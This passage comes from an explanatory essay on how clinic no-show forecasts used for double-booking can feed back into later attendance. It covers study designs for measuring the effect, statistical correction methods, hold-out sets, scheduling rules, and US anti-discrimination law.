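Patients who stop booking don't appear in no-show figures. Suppose 200 patients need a follow-up, and half of them had a long wait at their last visit. Of the 100 who saw the clinician on time, 90 book again and 18 of those don't come. Of the 100 who waited, 80 book again and 14 of those don't come. The clinic sees 72 patients from the first group and only 66 from the second, but the no-show rate is 20% in the first group and 17.5% in the second, so long waits seem to improve attendance.

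A better outcome to measure is whether the clinic saw each patient who was due back within, say, six months. The clinician should write down the recommended date before the patient leaves, so that patients who don't need to return aren't counted as losses. Patients who switch to another clinic will still look as if they gave up, unless an insurer or a regional health service can match the records.

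### A lottery for the shared slots

The most direct test is for the clinic to take the patients it is willing to double-book, such as everyone with a no-show forecast above 20%, and randomly assign each one to a shared slot or their own. It then compares the two groups' attendance at the next visit. Because the assignment is random, differences in forecast can't produce a false effect like the nine-point gap calculated earlier for patients whom waiting did not affect.

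The number of patients needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the no-show rates in the two groups. The factor 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a rise from 20% to 23%, the clinic needs about 2,940 patients in each group. The same formula works if the outcome is the share of patients whom the clinic did not see within six months.

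Only patients who came to the first visit count towards that number, because the others never experienced the slot. Leaving the others out doesn't bias the comparison, because patients don't know in advance whether they are sharing a slot, so the lottery can't affect who comes. If 30% miss the first visit, the clinic has to enrol 4,200 patients per group. A clinic where 20 eligible patients attend each day would need well over a year to fill the groups.

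Even 2,940 patients per group may be too few, because a patient who shares a slot doesn't always wait. In the five-patient session, d had a 30% chance of a half-hour wait. If such a wait makes the next no-show three percentage points more likely, sharing the slot adds only 0.9 points on average, and detecting that takes about 31,500 patients per group. A group of 2,940 is enough only if a half-hour wait adds ten points, which is near the top of the plausible range. A single clinic could improve its chances of detecting an effect by keeping each patient in the same group for a year. Any effects of repeated bad visits would then add up, and the study would also show whether several long waits do more harm than the sum of single ones.

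The comparison group needs careful placing because double-booking a slot can also delay the patients after it. Patient c, who had her own slot right after the pair, had an expected wait of 10.8 minutes, longer than the 9 minutes for d and e. Comparing d with c could therefore suggest that sharing a slot was harmless. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discuss this problem as interference, in which one person's treatment changes another's outcome. The clinic can avoid it by giving the comparison patients slots before the pair, or by randomising whole sessions, as the Boston dermatology trial did. The individual lottery, with next-visit attendance as the outcome, is a proposal.

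If the lottery includes only patients who would otherwise have shared a slot, nobody is worse off than under the clinic's existing rule, and half of them get their own slot. But the clinic then loses half its double-bookings. To keep the same number, it must include twice as many patients, some of whom would have had their own slot, and an ethics committee may reasonably object to that.

### Patients on either side of a cut-off

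A clinic that double-books every patient above a fixed no-show forecast can estimate how double-booking affects later attendance by comparing patients just above and just below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 20%, patients at 19.9% and 20.1% are almost alike, but only the second group is double-booked. The clinic can plot the next-visit no-show rate against the forecast, fit a line on each side of the cut-off, and measure the jump between the lines there. This method, regression discontinuity, is often used to study decisions that follow a rule. Its use here is also a proposal.

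The fitted lines are essential because a plain comparison would show a two-point gap even if double-booking had no effect. Patients with forecasts between 18% and 20% have an average forecast of about 19%, while those between 20% and 22% average about 21%.

The method assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off. If the clinic also phones everyone above 20%, the jump combines the benefit of the call with the harm of the shared slot. Receptionists who make exceptions for patients they know would also blur the result. The jump shows the effect only for patients near the cut-off. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that extending it to others, such as patients with a 50% forecast, requires the forecast to have the same effect whatever the patient's characteristics.

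This design changes nobody's care, so it raises few ethical problems beyond the use of patients' records. But it needs many records. If one attended visit in ten has a forecast within two points of the cut-off, the clinic must go through 58,800 attended visits to find 5,880 patients, and fitting the lines raises the number further.

Software that optimises a whole session has no single cut-off. A patient might share a slot on a day when everyone else on the list is likely to attend, but have her own slot on another day. Comparing patients with equal forecasts who did and did not share a slot could serve the same purpose, as long as who else was on the list is unrelated to their later attendance.

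### Whether the other patient came

Double-booking also creates random waits for patients who share slots. Patient d waits only if e comes, which d cannot influence. The clinic can therefore compare double-booked patients whose slot partner came with those whose partner did not. In the five-patient session, the first group waits 15 minutes on average and the second doesn't wait at all. If the first group's no-show rate at the next visit is 1.5 percentage points higher, each minute of waiting adds 0.1 points, or three points per half hour.

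Comparing patients by a chance event that affects their wait is fairer than comparing them by the wait itself, which also depends on how punctual they were. Statisticians call such an event an instrumental variable. The result combines the effects of the wait and a shorter visit, since a clinician with two patients in one slot may hurry both.

The design assumes that the partner's attendance is connected with the patient's later attendance only through waiting. Snow could break this assumption, because the partner may stay at home, and a patient who comes anyway is probably more determined than most and likely to keep her next appointment too. The study would then exaggerate the harm of waiting. Comparing patients within the same day and leaving out relatives who booked together both reduce this problem. The analysis also has to adjust for the partner's forecast, because software that pairs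 patients by risk gives high-risk patients partners who often fail to come. The clinic can check the design by looking at patients' attendance before the shared visit, which should be the same whether or not the partner came.

The table shows how many attending patients the lottery and this design each need in total, assuming 20% would miss their next visit if they did not have to wait.

| Design | Half-hour wait adds 3 points | Half-hour wait adds 10 points |
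|---|---|---|
| Lottery for shared slots | 63,000 | 5,900 |
| Whether the other patient came | 23,800 | 2,200 |

The lottery needs more patients because its double-booked group includes the 40% who had no wait because their partner never came. The partner comparison is probably the best place to start, since it uses records a clinic may already have and changes nobody's appointment, but it too is only a proposal. It can't measure the harm to patients like c, whom the clinic books after the pair.

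### A group whose forecasts nobody uses

A clinic can also keep a permanent comparison group. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when an organisation replaces a risk model with one trained on outcomes that the old model influenced. They assumed that acting on a high score lowers the risk, as reminder calls do, and found that successive scores may settle or swing back and forth, as in the earlier examples of retraining. A better-fitting method can even appear to perform worse than the one it replaces, so managers may keep the old model.

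Double-booking has the opposite effect, so retraining would overstate a patient's risk instead of understating it. One remedy that Liley and colleagues suggest, a hold-out set, still applies. In each period, the organisation chooses a random group for whom nobody uses the score, and trains the next model only on that group.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large the group should be. The total cost is

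cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where N is the number of people, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people. Holding out more people raises the first term, but it also improves the model and so lowers k₂. Their worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, in a population with about 400,000 pregnancies over five years. The best hold-out set was about 10,300 women, or 2.6%. A second method of estimation gave 13,300 with almost the same total cost. They advise erring on the large side, because costs can rise faster when the group is too small.

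Under common conditions, the best size for a hold-out set grows with the square root of the population, so small populations must hold out a larger share. If everything else matched the pre-eclampsia example, a clinic with 40,000 patients would hold out about 3,200, or 8%. At the specialty clinic that Samorani and colleagues studied, dropping individual forecasts for all patients lowered schedule quality by 14%, so dropping them for 8% of patients might lower it by around 1%. Clinics that shared a model could also share a hold-out set.

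A group large enough for training may be too small to reveal the loop. If a fifth of its 3,200 patients had high forecasts, the clinic would have 640 to compare with the double-booked patients. It would need about 1,400 to detect a three-point rise in the no-show rate, however many double-booked patients there were.

The clinic should hold out whole patients rather than single appointments, for as long as it follows them, because a patient's attendance history carries the effects of earlier shared slots into her next forecast. Liley and colleagues' main model avoids this problem by assuming that new people arrive in every round. High-risk patients who weren't double-booked can't replace a hold-out set, since a receptionist may have spared them for a reason. Staff may also learn which patients the software usually flags and double-book similar patients in the hold-out group by hand. Haidar-Wehbe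 and colleagues suggest giving the two groups to different staff. If the clinic wants to detect the loop as well as train a model, the software should still calculate the hold-out patients' forecasts but hide them from schedulers.

The ethical objection to hold-out sets in medicine is that some patients lose the benefit of a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a hold-out set, everybody eventually gets a worse score, and that holding people out is easier to justify where the stakes are low. In predictive overbooking, held-out patients with high forecasts would probably be better off, while the clinic and the patients who took their places in shared slots would bear the burden. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues tested their method only in simulations. The control groups in the trials of reminder calls were in effect temporary hold-out sets, because the clinics had those patients'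 forecasts and did not phone them.

### Estimating the effect from records

Each of these designs provides some variation in slots or waits that the patient's characteristics don't explain. Statistical methods for measuring performative effects usually need such variation too. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose a simple method, which they call predicting from predictions. The analyst trains a second model that takes the patient's characteristics and the old forecast as inputs, then uses this model to estimate what would happen if the forecast were different.

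This fails if the forecast is a fixed function of the same characteristics. Suppose a predictor uses only lead time and adds two points to the forecast for each extra week. In the records, the no-show rate rises 2.5 points with each extra week. The week itself may add two points, and the higher forecast may add the other half-point by sending patients to shared slots. Or the week may add all 2.5 points, with no loop. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so collecting more records would not show which is right.

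Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that an analyst can recover the forecast's effect on no-shows if the forecast, or the decision based on it, is partly random, as in a lottery. The analyst can sometimes also recover it if the forecast changes in steps, as with a cut-off, or if the predictor is more complicated than the patients' real behaviour. For instance, if the forecast rises in a curve with lead time, and the analyst knows that the direct effect of lead time is a straight line, any curve in the no-show rate must come from the forecast. A clinic would rarely know the shape of the direct effect, so the lottery and the cut-off are safer.

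A test of the method used US census data on income and an invented rule for how people react to forecasts. When none of these conditions held, a new model predicted worse with the old forecast as an input than without it. With a little random noise in the forecasts, the method worked well. But the test assumed that a forecast changes only the outcome, and only for the person it is about, which is not true when patients share appointment slots.

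Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, estimate what a person's risk would be if nobody used the system. Their procedure is called repeated regression. In a clinic it would have four steps:

1. Using records from the period of predictive overbooking, fit a model that predicts next-visit attendance from the patient's characteristics and the slot she had.
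2. Find out which slot each patient would have had without the forecasts.
3. Use the model to predict each patient's attendance after that slot.
4. Fit a second model that reproduces those predictions from the patient's characteristics alone.

The second model doesn't need to know the slot, so the clinic can use it when a patient books. For the second step, a scheduler could choose a slot before seeing the forecast, and the software could store that choice. If the clinic wants to know whether patients would attend if given ordinary slots, it can enter an ordinary slot for everyone.

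The procedure works only if the clinic has recorded every variable through which the system affects attendance, and every variable that influenced both the choice of slot and attendance. Boeken and colleagues call such a set of variables a domain pivot. If receptionists tended to double-book callers who sounded unsure about coming, and nobody recorded that uncertainty, the estimate would be wrong. The clinic also needs similar patients in both double-booked and single-booked slots, which it won't have if it always double-books patients with high no-show forecasts. Assigning even a small share of patients to slots at random would fix that.

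The procedure can also estimate whether patients who never rebooked would have attended a next visit, provided the clinic recorded what affects both rebooking and attendance, such as the wait. A clinic unwilling to randomise anything might look at work by Gary Cheng, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, listed in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, on estimating performative effects without random treatment.

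### Changing the forecast

The loop is probably too weak for most single clinics to detect, so it makes sense for them to adopt corrections that take little effort without waiting for proof that it exists.

One correction is to forecast how likely the patient would be to miss the visit if all her earlier visits had been in ordinary slots. A missed visit would then have less effect on the next forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that a bank whose high interest rates cause defaults make its forecast conditional on the interest rate. In the example of two identical patients with different stable forecasts, both would get 15%, below the 20% cut-off.

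The corrected forecast is too low for patients who have already had bad visits. If ten of them miss 25% of appointments and the forecast is 15%, the clinic expects 1.5 no-shows but gets 2.5 on average. It can avoid most of this problem by using the ordinary, accurate forecast to decide how many extra patients to book and the corrected one to decide who shares a slot. Neither forecast is false, which addresses Zezulka and Genin's objection to disguising instructions as predictions.

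The corrected forecast will still be too high if it uses a raw attendance history. Among the hundred patients like Ruth, 30 missed the June visit after a long wait, and 20 of them would have missed it anyway. The clinic could count a no-show that follows a long wait as two-thirds of a no-show. If a long wait raises the no-show rate by only three points, from 20% to 23%, the right weight is 20/23, or 0.87, and the adjustment hardly matters.

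A simpler correction is to give older visits less weight. Suppose a patient missed a visit two years ago and has kept one every six months since, including one today. Her share of missed visits is 20%. If the weight of a visit halves each year, the share falls to about 9%. With Alananzeh and colleagues' figure for the effect of past no-shows, her forecast no-show risk falls from 10.5% to 8.3%.

Fading alone does nothing for a patient whose only visit was a no-show, because her no-show share stays at 100% whatever weight the visit has. The software can solve this by treating every patient as if she had five additional visits with the clinic's average no-show rate. If that average is 10%, a single new no-show gives her a share of 25%, which falls to 14% after two years. Fading makes the forecasts somewhat less accurate, since old no-shows help to predict new ones. It also doesn't help much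 if the clinic keeps giving the patient bad visits, because each new no-show enters the record at full weight.

### Changing who shares a slot

A limit on how often the clinic may double-book the same patient, such as never twice in a row, makes her slot depend less on her forecast and gives her a better chance to improve her record. In the earlier example, a patient needed to keep four visits in a row to escape her high forecast, and had a 32% chance of doing so if she always shared a slot. If she shared only every second time, her chance would be 41%.

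The limit has to cover the slot after the pair as well. In the five-patient session, c, d and e have the same forecast, so c could take e's place in the shared slot without making the schedule worse, but e would then follow the pair and wait longer than before. To spare her any wait, the clinic could give her the 9:00 slot, pair c with d at 9:30, and book a and b after them. Total waiting would rise from 23.1 to 29.3 minutes, idle time from 17.8 to 20.7 and overtime from 5.8 to 8.7. If an idle minute has five times the weight of a waiting minute, the weighted total of all three rises by 27%. Much of the extra waiting falls on a and b, who nearly always come. A larger clinic with many likely no-shows and few shared slots could rotate those patients, so its schedule would worsen less.

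A clinic can also respond to a high no-show forecast by offering help and asking the patient what they need, instead of double-booking the slot. This takes staff time, as in the trials of outreach calls. The clinic has to ask because records are a poor guide to why patients miss appointments. Rajabzadeh's *Counterfactual Prescriptions via Hierarchical ML for Missed Chemotherapy Appointment Prevention* (2025) used data on 1.8 million appointments at a Boston cancer centre to predict which of five kinds of reason explained each missed one. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was only 0.57 for cancellations and 0.54 for no-shows, where 1 is perfect. The records gave no reasons for no-shows, so Rajabzadeh had to infer them from late cancellations.

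The thesis also simulated remedies by changing the model's inputs. Reminders and changes to lead time had little effect. Seeing the same clinician more consistently lowered predicted cancellations by more than 2%, but slightly raised predicted no-shows. These results are changes in the model's output, and patients may react differently. A clinic that asks a patient directly could learn that she needs an appointment after her shift, but it should then avoid giving her a shared slot.

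### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The government's rule on Section 1557 (Federal Register, 2024) requires health care organisations to make reasonable efforts to find out which "patient care decision support tools" use inputs such as race, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024), this duty took effect on 1 May 2025.

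The provision doesn't cover predictive overbooking. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that it applies to tools for clinical decisions and excludes patient scheduling, billing and building management. Commenters had told the Department of Health and Human Services that scheduling algorithms could discriminate, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the department's civil rights office asked for more information on whether to extend the rule to those algorithms.

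A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025. According to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2026), the court removed only the provisions that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, and the rest of the rule remains in force. The court did not list the provision on decision-support tools, and the notice doesn't extend that provision to scheduling.

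The general ban on discrimination, however, covers the whole health programme, so it probably applies to a schedule that deliberately gives one racial group worse slots. As Hoffman and Podgurski point out, patients can't sue over unintentional discrimination, which is the kind a no-show predictor is most likely to cause. A clinic that also used no-show forecasts to choose treatments might come under the stricter provision.

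Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the European Union treated each update of a clinical risk score as a new score that needed approval, and that the United Kingdom would count a score as a medical device if it prescribed a particular intervention. Software that only fills appointment slots probably falls outside both rules, so a clinic in either place could retrain its no-show predictor on its own double-bookings without asking a device regulator.
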